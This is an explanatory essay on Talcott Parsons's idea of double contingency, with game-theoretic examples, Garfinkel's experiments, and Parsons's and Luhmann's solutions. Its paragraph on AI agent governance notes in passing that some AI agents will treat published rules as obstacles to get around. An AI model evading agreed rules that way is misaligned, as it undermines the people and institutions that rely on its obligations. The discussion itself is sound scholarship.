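# Parsons's Double Contingency and the Problem of Mutual Prediction

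## What Parsons meant by double contingency

Double contingency is a sociological term for a feature of nearly all dealings between people. What each person gets out of an encounter depends on what the other does, what each does depends on what they expect the other to do, and both know this. The American sociologist Talcott Parsons introduced the term in 1951 and built his theory of social order on it, since two people in this position seem to have no fixed point from which either could begin to predict the other. Game theorists, economists and philosophers have worked on the same problem under other names.

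Two people walking toward each other on a narrow path illustrate double contingency. Each can keep to their own left or right. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass. If one keeps left and the other right, they block each other and have to stop. Parsons called the actor whose viewpoint an analysis takes *ego* and the other actor *alter*, and the same names can be used for the walkers.

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, puts numbers on this. A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is for a player. Here each walker gets 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't (ego's payoff stands first):

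| | Alter keeps left | Alter keeps right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ego keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ego keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A *best response* is a choice that does at least as well as any other, given what the other player does. Let q be the probability that alter keeps left. Keeping left earns ego q on average, and keeping right earns 1 − q. So left is ego's best response when q is above 1/2, right is when q is below 1/2, and both are best responses when q is exactly 1/2.

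A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices, one per player, each a best response to the others. Both walkers keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. One keeping left and the other right is not, because either walker would gain by switching alone. A third equilibrium uses *mixed strategies*, in which a player chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose ego keeps left with probability p strictly between 0 and 1. That can be a best response only if left and right give ego the same expected payoff, so q, alter's probability of keeping left, must be 1/2. Alter is then mixing too, so by the same argument p must be 1/2. In this equilibrium each walker tosses a coin. They pass half the time and get an average payoff of 1/2 each, which is worse for both than if they always kept left or always kept right together.

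That is the complete list, but it doesn't help the walkers much. Ego and alter should each keep left if the other will, and keep right if the other will.

### The problem Parsons started from

Parsons (1902–79) taught at Harvard. LIT Verlag, which published a manuscript he wrote in 1939, calls him one of the most influential and most controversial sociological theorists of the twentieth century. According to the encyclopedia entry *Parsons, Talcott*, his fellow American sociologist C. Wright Mills mocked his way of theorising in a 1959 book.

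In *The Structure of Social Action* (1937), Parsons followed one line of thought through a small group of writers, most of them sociologists. He took his central problem from Thomas Hobbes, which was how social order is possible if people only pursue their own interests. Hobbes assumed that people have wants and choose effective means of satisfying them, which can include force and fraud. When two people want the same thing, each has reason to overpower the other first, and without a common authority life becomes a war of everyone against everyone. Hobbes's solution was a contract to obey a sovereign. Parsons objected that to agree to this contract, people had to understand the situation as a whole and look past their own next advantage, which Hobbes had not allowed them to do until then.

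The path game contains no such conflict. Both walkers want to pass, but they can still fail. If one side of the path were muddy, they would also disagree about who had to step in it, which is closer to Hobbes's problem. Parsons recognized both difficulties in *The Social System* (1951), where he wrote that expectations and double contingency together create a problem of order. He divided it into order in the symbols that make communication possible and order in people's motives, and kept the word "Hobbesian" for the problem of motives. This distinction matters because a remedy for conflicting interests need not solve the problem of mutual prediction. For example, a sovereign could punish assault without settling which side two peaceful walkers should take.

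### The definitions of 1951 and 1968

The other book of 1951, *Toward a General Theory of Action* (Parsons and Shils, 1951), has the fullest early account. It opens with a "General Statement" under the names of nine social scientists, which came out of a Harvard project that met weekly from September 1949 to January 1950. Members could add initialled notes of dissent, but only two added notes of any kind.

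Parsons and his co-authors begin by contrasting food with other people. A person's behaviour toward food depends on what he expects of it, but he doesn't suppose that it expects anything of him. A mother or a friend does have expectations of him, and acts on them. They write that food is not an alter "at least as it approaches the state of edibility", presumably because a live deer reacts to the hunter and its meat doesn't.

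When dealing with another person, ego has to consider both what alter could do and which of those things alter will select, and the selection depends on what ego does. The statement's term for this is the *complementarity of expectations*. The two actors need not expect the same things. A patient expects a diagnosis, and a doctor expects an honest account of the symptoms. Their expectations are complementary because each takes into account what the other expects when acting. Alter's reactions to what ego does are *sanctions*, good or bad, and they matter to ego because alter can change ego's circumstances and because ego cares whether alter approves.

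In Parsons's definition, ego's gratifications "are contingent on his selection among available alternatives". Alter's reaction, in turn, is contingent on ego's selection and results from "a complementary selection on alter's part".

This is an odd way to define a mutual relation, because both dependencies start from ego's choice. Certain satisfactions follow from that choice, and so does alter's reaction. Nothing in the two sentences makes ego's choice depend on alter's. If ego steps to the left in plain view and alter then reacts, the walkers have no difficulty. The mutual part comes from the page before, where the authors say that the obverse is true for alter and that expectations operate on both sides of the relation.

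*The Social System* is similarly one-directional. In it, Parsons contrasted being treated according to what one is with being treated according to what one does. A duke's son may think that, because of what he is, people will react to him in one of several ways. Someone whose standing rests on achievement has to think that the problem they set the other person depends on which option they take, and that the other person will answer from a set of options that already takes account of that choice. The second case adds what Parsons called the second contingency factor.

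In his 1968 entry *Social Interaction* for the *International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences*, Parsons stated the idea more symmetrically than before. Each actor is both an agent and an object, to himself and to the others, because he knows, uses means and judges, and is also known, used as a means and judged. From this Parsons derived what he now called the fundamental proposition of double contingency. Any creature's success depends on how well it understands and handles the things around it, and where the most important of those things also act, success also depends on their "action or intervention in the course of events". He mentioned in passing that game theory was perhaps the most sophisticated analysis of the matter, and that each further participant multiplies the contingency.

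Commentators have had trouble saying which two contingencies make it double. Vanderstraeten (2002), in *Parsons, Luhmann and the Theorem of Double Contingency*, observes that the 1968 wording strictly describes a double "double contingency", since the condition holds once for ego and once for alter. Strydom (2001), in *The Problem of Triple Contingency in Habermas*, argues that the two dependencies Parsons listed in 1968 are not the two he meant, and that the doubling lies in the relation between two people who each have a view of self and other. Strydom's reading fits the example of the path better, because ego's dependence on the width of the path is also a contingency but doesn't make the walkers hesitate.

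### From expecting behaviour to expecting expectations

In the first chapter of *The Social System*, Parsons compared interaction with a standard animal experiment, in which an animal has to learn that a black panel means food and a white one means none. The animal may learn slowly, but the meaning of the black panel does not change with what the animal does. A person, by contrast, can react in many ways, and the reaction depends on the action that provokes it. A sign exchanged between people therefore has to keep its meaning through many more "ifs", including, Parsons wrote, the permutations and combinations of both parties' alternatives.

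Parsons didn't count the possible rules, but their number grows fast in the path example, where ego and alter can each go left or right. Alter has four possible rules for reacting to ego's move: always go left, always go right, copy ego, or do the opposite. Ego then has 16 possible rules for choosing a move based on alter's rule. Alter has 65,536 for choosing based on ego's rule, and the series has no natural stopping point.

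A short inference leads ego up the series. Parsons and Shils spelled it out later in their volume, in a passage that Vanderstraeten quotes. Ego wants to know what alter will do and believes that alter's expectations influence alter's behaviour. So ego has to attend both to alter's likely behaviour and to "what ego interprets to be alter's expectations relative to ego's behavior". In Vanderstraeten's summary, ego needs to expect alter's expectations. Such an *expectation of expectations* is what ego thinks alter expects ego to do.

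In the path example, let r be the probability alter assigns to ego keeping left. Alter wants to pass and will keep left if r is above 1/2, so ego should keep left if ego thinks r is above 1/2. Ego therefore has to estimate alter's estimate of what ego will do, rather than estimate alter's movements directly.

Parsons used "expectation" for both forecasts and demands. "I expect you at eight" can be either. When ego anticipates alter's probable reaction, the word means a forecast. When Parsons wrote that expectations in part set standards for an actor's behaviour, and that alter rewards ego for meeting them, it means a demand. The two can differ, as when a teacher predicts that a pupil will be late but still requires the pupil to be on time. Parsons resolved double contingency through shared norms, which are a much shorter step from demands than from forecasts alone.

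### Two senses of "contingent", and the circle

The word "contingent" is also ambiguous. In ordinary English, one thing is contingent *on* another if it depends on the other. In philosophy, a fact is contingent if it could have been otherwise. Vanderstraeten argues that Parsons mostly meant dependence, and that the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who adopted the concept, returned to the philosophical sense.

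The two senses of contingency can occur separately. An automatic door depends on the person walking up to it, but once they approach, it has to open. A roulette ball could land elsewhere, but where it lands doesn't depend on what the gambler expects. Neither puts anyone in the walkers' position, since a person can simply walk up to the door and a gambler can work out the odds. Alter is harder to deal with because alter could go left or right and chooses according to what alter expects of ego.

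Parsons had both ideas, dependence on others and the possibility of acting otherwise, even if he used "contingency" only for the first. The General Statement requires a description of action to include the alternatives an actor could have selected but did not, and the definition of double contingency refers to selection among alternatives. Vanderstraeten's contrast is fair as a matter of emphasis, but the emphasis changes how one sees the problem. If the problem is that two people depend on each other, one can look for a way to make that dependence run smoothly, but no arrangement permanently removes each person's ability to do something else.

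When each person's action depends on the other's, the dependence is circular. If each walker waits to find out what the other will do so that he can do the same, neither moves. Vanderstraeten makes the general point that no action can take place if alter makes his action depend on ego's while ego wants to connect his own to alter's. Trying to predict instead of waiting doesn't break the circle. To predict alter, ego needs to know alter's prediction of ego. If alter predicts well, that prediction is the choice ego is still trying to make.

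The rule can be read as a pair of equations or as a procedure. If a is ego's move and b is alter's, the equations a = b and b = a have two solutions, both left and both right. But someone who tries to compute a by first finding b, and b by first finding a, can never start. An outside observer can therefore identify the outcomes that would satisfy both walkers, even though the walkers have no first step.

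The General Statement does not describe this deadlock. It goes straight from double contingency to the need for stable meanings and norms. In 1968 Parsons described the danger as instability, which he thought was far greater among interacting people than for an isolated actor among physical things, and he credited Hobbes with the analysis. He also thought interaction could bring a benefit, because people whose independent actions fit together have more freedom to act than a Robinson Crusoe with the same abilities has alone.

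The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, as Strydom reads him, seems at first to dismiss double contingency as a pseudo-problem that comes from starting with isolated, calculating individuals, but then accepts it once the two parties are speakers who can say yes or no to each other's claims. Parsons had partly anticipated the complaint. In 1968 he warned that an interacting pair is a limiting case, useful in the way single-celled organisms are useful to a biologist, and that treating it as typical favours the picture of society as a collection of private wants. Luhmann, too, granted that pure double contingency, in which two strangers have nothing to go on, never occurs in real societies. The imagined case helps show what people must already bring to real encounters.

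### Where the idea came from

Parsons's account of his sources in the 1968 article begins with Descartes, who lacked the idea because he considered only a knower and physical objects, which do not respond to being known. From Sigmund Freud, Parsons took the idea that a child not only adapts to its parents but also takes their standards into its own personality. Émile Durkheim, the French sociologist, had reached a similar result by starting from society, which he treated as an environment that makes demands, punishes and rewards, and whose standards its members also internalize. The American sociologist Charles Horton Cooley argued that a self forms only in dealings with others. George Herbert Mead, a philosopher at Chicago, went further and treated the individual as both subject and object within the same relationship. Of these four, Mead comes closest to the example of the walkers, and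 Strydom finds the core of double contingency in his phrase about "taking the attitude of the other". But Strydom finds the mutual spiral itself most clearly in a writer Parsons left out, the Austrian Alfred Schutz, who in 1932 described two people watching each other: "I will see that you have seen it, and so on". Strydom suspects that Parsons had Schutz in mind all the same, but the evidence is thin, since it consists of an indirect mention of phenomenology, Schutz's school, in a remark about a third sociologist.

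The psychologist Robert Sears may well have contributed to the idea too. He was one of the nine signatories of the General Statement and belonged to the small group that discussed its drafts. His own chapter in the volume has a section headed "Monadic and dyadic units" (units of one person and of two), so he was thinking about the pair as a unit while the group was working out its statement. There is no sign that he supplied the term. In the preface, Parsons singled out the anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn for stimulating the group's new insights. Parsons's 1968 article refers to the 1951 texts as "my own earlier formulations" and does not include Sears in its bibliography.

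### Two kinds of equilibrium

Parsons also used the word "equilibrium", but in a different sense from Nash. In the sixth chapter of *The Social System*, he described an established state of a social system as an equilibrated process in which each person conforms to the other's expectations, and the other's rewarding reactions strengthen the disposition to keep conforming. The equilibrium can also be *moving*, meaning that the system changes in an orderly way.

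On the path, the coin-toss arrangement is a Nash equilibrium but hardly an equilibrium in Parsons's sense, since the walkers collide half the time and neither is living up to anything the other expects. Whether an equilibrium in Parsons's sense is also a Nash equilibrium depends on what counts as a payoff. Parsons's conforming actors keep to a rule partly because they have made it their own and would feel bad about breaking it. If the payoffs include that feeling and the other person's approval, conforming is each actor's best response to the other's conforming, which makes a Nash equilibrium. If they include only material advantage, it may not be one, since someone may keep a promise that they would gain materially by breaking.

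Parsons's equilibrium also includes a tendency to recover from disturbance, which Nash's definition does not require. Two walkers who always keep left and two who each toss a fair coin are both in Nash equilibrium, but only the first pair tends to recover. If both always keep left and ego gets careless, doing so only nine times in ten, alter still expects a payoff of 0.9 from keeping left and 0.1 from keeping right. Alter therefore continues to keep left, and ego does best to return to doing so every time. If both are tossing coins and ego's comes up left 51 times in a hundred, alter's best response is to keep left every time. Ego's best response is then to do the same, so they do not return to tossing coins.

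Parsons's "first law of social process" holds that people who have begun to meet each other's expectations will continue to do so. He considered this tendency basic and thought no special mechanism was needed to explain it. He thought theorists did need to explain how newcomers learn their roles and why some people deviate. He admitted that the law was an assumption and contradicted much common sense in the social sciences. It also applies only to an interaction that is already under way. It implies that the walkers will keep left tomorrow if they kept left today, but to explain their first meeting Parsons had to rely on the norms that each had learned beforehand.

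## Parsons's solution: shared symbols, norms and sanctions

Parsons thought that ego and alter can predict each other because both have learned the same rules. His account has four steps. Gestures acquire a stable meaning, and sharing them brings norms. People then react well to those who follow the norms and badly to those who don't, and finally each person makes the norms part of their personality. The example of the walkers on the narrow path is a good test of how much each step achieves.

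### Gestures, symbols and norms

In a passage that Vanderstraeten quotes, Parsons and Shils held that ego can anticipate alter only if alter's options are stable in two respects. The options must be realistic for alter, and they must keep their meaning for ego. A sway of the shoulders to the left doesn't help ego if it means "I am going left" one day and "after you" the next. Parsons and Shils described two people as having a common culture when a gesture means roughly the same thing to both of them across many occasions.

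In *The Social System*, Parsons explained that a symbol's meaning can't be tied to one particular situation, because the situations of two actors are never identical. Suppose ego and alter are walking toward each other on a path, with a hedge on ego's left and alter's right. If both follow the rule "keep to the hedge", they collide. If both follow "keep left", they pass, because they face opposite ways and so keep to opposite sides. "Keep left" also works on paths that have no hedge. Parsons added that symbols like this probably can't arise or last unless people use them to communicate. Symbols and interaction therefore depend on each other, and he set aside the question of how they got started.

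To be understood, people have to use symbols the way others do, so communication itself requires some conformity. If a guide says "left" but means right, the group will go the wrong way. Parsons and Shils extended this point to conduct in general, and called a culture "a set of norms for action" as well as a set of symbols.

This step is bigger than it looks, because a rule about what a gesture means is not a rule about what to do. Suppose two walkers, ego and alter, agree that a sway to the left announces a step to the left, and both signal honestly. If ego sways left just as alter sways right, they understand each other but are still about to collide. If both then change sides in response, they are about to collide again. To get past, they need a rule about which side to take or who gives way. Parsons partly acknowledged the difference in his 1968 article, where he wrote that language is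 not a primary norm of social systems in the way that law is.

### Rewards, punishments and conscience

In Parsons's account, ego soon learns to hope for some of alter's reactions and fear others, and tends to act in ways that bring about the favorable ones. If the two share a clear standard, alter will tend to react well when ego conforms to it and badly when ego departs from it. These reactions count as sanctions even if alter has no intention of influencing ego. Ego also comes to expect them, and what ego experiences as a sanction is, for alter, part of behaving as a person in alter's position should, so the two sets of expectations fit together.

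The path game shows how much sanctions can affect ego's choice. Suppose the norm is to keep left, and an alter who keeps left scowls at an ego who blocks the way by keeping right. Let s be the amount the scowl subtracts from ego's payoff, and let q again be the probability that alter keeps left. Ego's average payoff is still q for keeping left, but is now 1 − q − sq for keeping right. Keeping left is therefore better whenever q is above 1/(2 + s).

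Without scowls that threshold is 1/2. If a scowl is as bad as failing to pass, so that s = 1, the threshold falls to 1/3, and ego will keep left on weaker evidence that alter will too. But no scowl, however severe, lowers the threshold to zero, so an ego who is sure that alter will keep right does best to keep right as well. Both keeping right is therefore still a Nash equilibrium, since they then pass each other and neither has a reason to scowl.

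Internalization is stronger. Parsons distinguished people who conform to a standard out of expediency from people who have absorbed it so thoroughly that they need to conform, largely regardless of what they gain. Suppose guilt lowers ego's payoff from keeping right by g, whatever alter does. Keeping right then earns 1 − q − g, and left is better whenever q is above (1 − g)/2. If g is greater than 1, this holds for every possible q, so ego keeps left without needing to predict what alter will do. If alter feels the same guilt, they always pass, and both keeping right is no longer an equilibrium.

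If alter comes from a town where people keep right and has an equally strong conscience, the two collide every time they meet, and neither will change. Internalization has removed the need to predict, but the result is good only if both have internalized the same standard.

Few people feel guilty about which side of a path they walk on, but Parsons was thinking of weightier roles, such as doctor and parent. He called a standard *institutionalized* when conforming to it both satisfies a person's own needs and brings good reactions from others. His "fundamental dynamic theorem of sociology" is that the stability of a social system depends on some degree of this fit between common values and personal needs. He exempted "the most evanescent interaction process", which may well include two strangers passing on a path. He gave two biological reasons why people absorb standards at all. Humans can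 learn many different patterns of behaviour, and they are sensitive to what others think of them, beginning with the infant's dependence on its parents.

### Learning a norm and already having one

Parsons's texts contain two accounts of where the shared standard comes from. In his 1951 writing, the standard often seems to grow out of the interaction itself. He wrote that as ego's satisfactions come to depend on alter's reactions, "a conditional standard comes to be set up" of what will and won't please alter. Vanderstraeten reconstructs this process as a series of small steps in which ego introduces an expectation and alter responds with another, which strengthens the first.

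This works well when alter already has a rule. A parent who keeps left can use smiles and tugs at the sleeve to teach a child to do the same. The parent won't adjust to the child, so the child has something fixed to learn, much like an animal learning which panel means food.

Sanctions work badly between two people who have no rule yet. Suppose ego keeps left, alter keeps right, and they collide and scowl at each other. Each can tell that the combination was bad, but not which of them should change. They will collide again if both switch sides or if neither does. People can use scowls to teach an existing standard, but these two have none. Chance might help, and Luhmann later based his own solution on the idea that any first move, even an accidental one, can give the other person something to go by.

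By 1968 Parsons clearly held that a shared standard exists before the interaction. He now considered a shared normative order the most important single condition for integrating an interaction system. He argued that a pair of people can never generate the rich common culture that makes their dealings meaningful and stable. "A dyad always presupposes a culture shared in a wider system", he wrote, and that culture has a much longer history than the pair does. His reasons were that interaction without a common language is very limited and that no pair makes up a whole society. Husbands and wives, for example, usually become parents and deal with many other people.

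On this view, the walkers keep left because both come from a population that keeps left, so they don't have to work out the rule between themselves. This explains well how two strangers coordinate on a first meeting. It doesn't explain how the population came to share the rule, which involves coordinating many more people.

Parsons also drew on game theory, which he thought had proved that a complex interaction system without rules, in which everyone rationally pursues their own interest, can't be stable. This is wrong, at least for simple games. Two walkers who both keep left are in a stable equilibrium even without a norm, though without one they lack a way to reach it.

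### Stability as an assumption

In the sixth chapter of *The Social System*, Parsons argues for a "law" that settled interaction tends to continue. He divides personality processes into learning, which changes a person, and defence and adjustment, which counteract disturbances. He notices that none of these keeps a stable pattern going. He argues that a stable pattern needs no such process, just as a moving body needs no force to keep it moving under Newton's law of inertia, and then applies this assumption to pairs of people who meet each other's expectations.

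The comparison has an important weakness, because Newton's law describes a body on which no net force acts, whereas ego and alter constantly act on each other. Alter keeps left only as long as alter expects ego to do the same. Their stability is more like that of two playing cards leaning against each other, and it is reasonable to ask why ego and alter keep each other steady.

For the path game, the payoffs answer that question. For norms in general, Parsons had most of an answer, because guilt and disapproval can make conforming worthwhile. But he would still have had to explain why alter goes on disapproving, since disapproving can be tiresome and sometimes risky. If disapproving is itself one of alter's duties, somebody has to react when alter neglects it, and somebody else has to react when that person fails to, and so on. Assuming persistence avoids this regress.

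The chapter explains even less about how norms originate. Parsons posed the problem of socialization by assuming that one actor hasn't yet learned a role and everything else is already in equilibrium. He can therefore explain how a newcomer learns the rule in a town where everyone keeps left, but not how the town came to have a rule, why the rule is left rather than right, or what happens when half the population moves in from somewhere else.

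### Garfinkel's spoiled games

Harold Garfinkel was at Harvard with Parsons before founding ethnomethodology, the study of the methods by which people make everyday life intelligible to one another. He thought sociologists spent too much effort on what keeps social life stable, and that it would be more efficient to start with something stable and see what causes trouble. Garfinkel (1963) took this approach in *A Conception of, and Experiments with, "Trust" as a Condition of Stable Concerted Actions*, disrupting several hundred games of ticktacktoe.

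Garfinkel chose games because their rules are explicit. A player expects the basic rules to hold whatever his own preferences, expects them to bind his opponent too, and expects the opponent to expect the same of him. Jarske (2016), in *Social Beings and Social Actions*, points out that the last expectation separates doing something together from two people doing similar things side by side. Garfinkel said that people who deal with each other on these terms *trust* each other, in a technical sense that Watson (2009), in *Constitutive Practices and Garfinkel's Notion of Trust*, describes as a background condition for actions that both parties can understand. Two card players who think badly of each other can still trust each other in this sense if each assumes they are playing the same game.

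The walkers trust each other if ego assumes that people keep left, that this rule applies to alter, and that alter thinks it applies to ego. They could go on to a fourth and fifth level of assumptions about each other's assumptions, but they have no reason to as long as nothing unusual happens.

Garfinkel's experimenters were 67 students from his courses, who each played with at least three people, 253 in all. The players ranged from children to people in their sixties, and from strangers to members of the student's own family. The student invited the player to go first. After the player made a mark, the student erased it, moved it to another square, and then made his own mark, trying to give no sign that anything was unusual. Afterwards the student wrote a detailed report.

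Of the 253 players, 240 (94.9%) reacted visibly, and 197 (77.9%) immediately tried to make sense of the move, either by asking for an explanation or by accusing or correcting the student. Garfinkel then compared how disturbed people were with how they had interpreted the move:

| How the player took the move | Players | Strongly disturbed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As part of a new game | 30 | 1 (3.3%) |
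| As no longer ticktacktoe, but no game they could identify | 114 | 33 (28.9%) |
| As ticktacktoe, with the student cheating | 103 | 51 (49.5%) |

People who held on to the old rules were the most upset. Familiarity made almost no difference, with 32.7% of strangers and 33.3% of family members strongly disturbed. Children aged 5 to 11 were more often strongly disturbed (49.0%) than adults aged 18 to 35 (27.6%), although Garfinkel's test for an effect of age fell just short of the usual threshold for significance.

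The first row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks. To count as strongly disturbed, a player had to show suspicion or ask for an explanation, among other things. Garfinkel put players who acted as though nothing needed explaining in the new-game group, so his definitions made that group likely to score low. The students who broke the rules also wrote the reports, and there was no comparison group whose games went normally. The difference between the other two groups is better evidence, and it supports the same conclusion.

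In less formal trials, Garfinkel sometimes swapped identical chess pieces before his move, which left the position unchanged. His opponents were baffled, tried to stop him and made him promise not to do it again, but they couldn't name the rule he had broken. He concluded that any list of rules ends in an unwritten "and so on" that players also rely on. Outside games, trivial oddities such as saying hello at the end of a conversation produced anxiety and indignation.

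These results support Parsons in that people evidently bring many shared expectations to an encounter and notice at once when those expectations fail. But they count against his emphasis on moral commitment, since hardly anyone is morally committed to the rules of ticktacktoe. Garfinkel suspected that people are upset by a threat to the normal order of events, and that the sacredness of a rule matters much less than sociologists had supposed. If so, much of the predictability Parsons attributed to conscience may rest on an assumption that things are as they usually are. According to Anne Warfield Rawls and Jason Turowetz, who introduce Garfinkel's *Parsons' Primer* (2019), Garfinkel saw himself as repairing Parsons's theory. He credited Parsons with reversing Hobbes's account, in which rational individuals make a social contract, by arguing that people can be rational individuals only if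 an unspoken contract is already in place.

The experiments reveal little about how background expectations arise. Garfinkel listed many differences between games and everyday life, including that players know the rules before they start and that playing doesn't change the rules or teach players anything new about them. Many adults could also quit the game without harming their relationship with the student, whereas a family or a job is harder to quit.

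The expectation of a shared rule can also be false without anyone noticing. Jarske recalls a card game in which she had misunderstood a rule. The players kept taking turns, though the game was getting nowhere, until someone remarked that it "has been dead for a while now". Their mistaken belief that they shared the rules had been enough to keep them playing for some time.

### Wrong's objection

The best-known attack on Parsons's fourth step came from the American sociologist Dennis Wrong. He presented it at a conference in August 1960 and published it the next year. Wrong argued that sociologists had come to imagine people as thoroughly socialized. Such a model "denies the reality of the Hobbesian question", because people who want only what the norms require pose no problem of order. He drew on Freud, who saw people as social but never completely so. According to the dictionary entry *over-socialized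 conception of man*, Wrong held that Parsons had lost Freud's tension between human nature and the demands of civilized life, and he rejected the idea that people simply seek acceptance.

Parsons answered Dennis H. Wrong in *Individual Autonomy and Social Pressure* (1962), published in the *Psychoanalytic Review*. He had already defended conformity in public. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Parsons Says Conformity Essential to Realizing* (1960), he told an audience that the "higher levels of freedom" most people value depend on complex organization, which requires a good deal of conformity. He argued that people gain these freedoms by giving up lower ones, such as doing as they please.

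*The Social System* also contains material for a defence. Parsons called a perfect match between personal motives and common values a limiting case, like the frictionless machine of physics, and said that nobody had ever observed one. He argued that two people in the same role will have different motives for filling it because they have other roles, private interests unrelated to society, and different constitutions. He also spent a chapter on deviance. Still, these are complications added to a picture of people who conform, and Wrong wanted conflict to be part of the theory from the start.

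How much this matters depends on the game. On the path, ego does best to keep left as long as alter does so more than half the time. The rule would therefore survive even if walkers were forgetful, rebellious or badly brought up, so for pure coordination Parsons didn't need the thorough socialization that Wrong objected to. Where people gain by breaking a rule that others keep, Parsons needed much more socialization, and Wrong's objection has force.

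### Culture as a given

Habermas and Luhmann made a more basic objection. In Vanderstraeten's summary, they argued that Parsons treats culture as already given, so he can't explain how it emerges, and the problem of order becomes a problem of education. Luhmann also complained that Parsons treated order as merely the prevention of disruption, which Luhmann called "a boycotting of boycotting", instead of explaining how order becomes possible and likely.

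Parsons's best reply is that real people always bring earlier social experience to an encounter, as Luhmann agreed. Any two strangers have had parents, a language and years of practice with other people. It is reasonable for a theory of how they coordinate to use these facts, since a theory that ignored them would not describe real people. Game theory also has to assume a good deal of shared knowledge.

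But this reply defends a theory of how culture coordinates people, and the objection was about where culture comes from. Parsons said that culture is the product of a long history, but if each generation learned its rules from the one before, this only moves the question back in time. He said little about the earliest stage beyond remarking that many groups of human ancestors probably failed to become fully human because they never developed language or some other essential part of culture. That might explain why the surviving groups have shared symbols, but not how any group arrived at them.

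Software agents are an unusual case because their designers can write the common norms down in advance. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, turns Parsons's later scheme of four functions that every society must fulfil into a plan for the institutions of an internet-wide society of AI agents. Ruan checked the agents and services around OpenClaw, a system for running autonomous agents, against 64 items derived from the scheme and found evidence for at most 19% of them and no shared normative grounding. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, proposes recording the agents' identities, contracts and rulings on a blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to alter, and fining agents that break the rules. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, and the paper promotes its system. Published commitments should reduce double contingency, because an agent that can read another's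 obligations and count on the fine can forecast the other's behaviour without relying on what the other expects of it. The forecast covers only what the contract covers, though, and Ruan accepts that some agents will treat the rules as obstacles to get around. He calls the scheme a design specification, not a prediction of behaviour, and relies on enforcement where Parsons relied on conscience.

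## Luhmann's solution: order that starts from any first move

Parsons needed a culture that existed before ego and alter met. Niklas Luhmann (1927–98) tried to do without one in the third chapter of *Social Systems* (German 1984, English 1995), which is about double contingency. He argued that two parties who agree on nothing can still build an order, because their situation is so open that whatever happens first settles something.

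### Two black boxes

An observer can see the inputs and outputs of a black box but not its workings. Luhmann described ego and alter as two black boxes that, "by whatever accident, come to have dealings with one another". Each determines its own behaviour by internal processes that the other never sees.

Ego can't work out those processes by watching alter, however long it watches, because alter could be following too many different rules. In the path game, an alter with no moods has four possible rules for reacting to ego's move. If alter has two moods, calm and annoyed, which affect how it reacts and which ego's moves can change, there are four combinations of ego's move and alter's mood. For each combination, the rule must set alter's move and its next mood, and there are four ways to do that, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 rules. With ten moods there are 20 combinations and 20 ways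 to fill in each, which makes 20 to the power of 20, or about 10 to the power of 26, rules. Some of these rules produce the same behaviour, but ego still can't test them one by one.

According to Kärtner's *Das Problem der doppelten Kontingenz als Ausgangsproblem des Sozialen* (2015), Luhmann thought that a mind couldn't calculate itself even if it were fully determined, and so has to regard itself as free. Double contingency, as Luhmann understood it, arises when two such minds also regard each other as free. On this view, the problem depends on how ego and alter treat each other, and it would arise even if both were fully determined.

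In Luhmann's solution, the two parties remain black boxes to each other. Each watches how the other responds, tries to influence those responses, and learns from the result. They deal with each other in only a few respects, and can learn enough about those. A shopper and a cashier can complete a sale while knowing almost nothing about each other's minds. Ego can therefore act and observe the response without working through the series of expectations about expectations.

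### Any first move

Luhmann accepted that ego and alter are stuck as long as each needs to know the other's action before acting. But he added that a pair in this position is "highly sensitive to almost any determination". In the path game, this means that weak evidence can decide ego's choice, but only when ego has no strong expectation already. Suppose ego thinks alter is equally likely to keep left or right, so q is 1/2 and ego has no reason to prefer either side. Then alter's left shoulder dips. Ego believes that people dip that shoulder 60% of the time when about to go left and 40% of the time when about to go right. By Bayes's rule, q rises to 0.6, and keeping left becomes ego's only best response. If ego had started out nearly sure that alter would keep right, with q at 0.1, the same dip would have raised q only to about 0.14, and ego would still have kept right.

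Luhmann also gave the two parties a reason to start. Parsons's actors want something from each other, while Luhmann's, as Kärtner explains, find the open situation unbearable, and each can assume that the other does too. They therefore share an interest in getting something settled before they have any norm in common.

Imagine two strangers at a small railway station with one bench and no train in sight.

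1. Ego sits down at the far end of the bench. He may only be avoiding a wet patch, but alter takes it as a sign that he wants to keep his distance.
2. Alter looks at the clock and sighs. She may be thinking about something else. Ego takes the sigh as a comment on the train.
3. Ego says that the trains on this line are always late. He has now treated the sigh as an opening and presented himself as a regular passenger. A minute ago alter could have sat in silence without meaning anything by it. If she does so now, she snubs him.
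4. Alter answers that she has a job interview at ten. Ego can ask about the interview, wish her luck or look for a way to get her there. It would be odd to start talking about football.
5. Ego suggests sharing a taxi. Alter can still refuse, but she would be refusing a particular offer, from a man she now knows a little about.

Luhmann wrote that strangers begin by indicating to each other how they see the situation, what their status is and what they intend. From then on they respond more and more to facts and expectations that they have created themselves. For Luhmann, this history produces the order that Parsons attributed to consensus, even though ego and alter haven't agreed on any norm and ego may have been wrong about the sigh.

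### Why the problem doesn't go away

Luhmann called double contingency an autocatalytic factor, a term he borrowed from chemistry. A catalyst speeds up a reaction without being used up, and an autocatalyst is also part of what it helps to produce. Once ego and alter are in the taxi, they no longer wonder whether to speak to each other, but they may wonder who will pay, and each will have a view about what the other expects. Every step settles one matter and opens others, and either of them could always do something else. Vanderstraeten concludes that, strictly speaking, nobody can solve the problem of double contingency.

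Luhmann distinguished two versions of double contingency. In the *pure* version, ego will do what alter wants if alter does what ego wants, and neither has anything else to go on. In the *structured* version, they choose among limited alternatives with some things already settled, as they do in the taxi. He thought that either version could dominate at different times, but that people who have built up expectations find it hard to return to having none. Former friends, for example, still have expectations of each other after they stop speaking.

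### Communication as the unit

Parsons built his theory from actions. Luhmann objected that an action belongs to one person, whereas the order that emerges on the bench belongs to neither. The sigh started a conversation only because alter sighed and ego took it as a remark. Luhmann therefore made communication the basic unit and defined it as a combination of three selections. On the bench, the *information* is that the train is late. The *utterance* is alter's sighing, when she could have kept quiet. The *understanding* is ego's taking the sigh as something she meant to convey.

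Esposito (2017), in *Artificial Communication?*, points out that communication defined this way starts with the receiver. If someone waves a fly away and a passer-by takes it for a greeting, communication has taken place, whatever the person meant. Luhmann's account needs this definition because an accident could not serve as a first move if a gesture counted only when its maker intended it.

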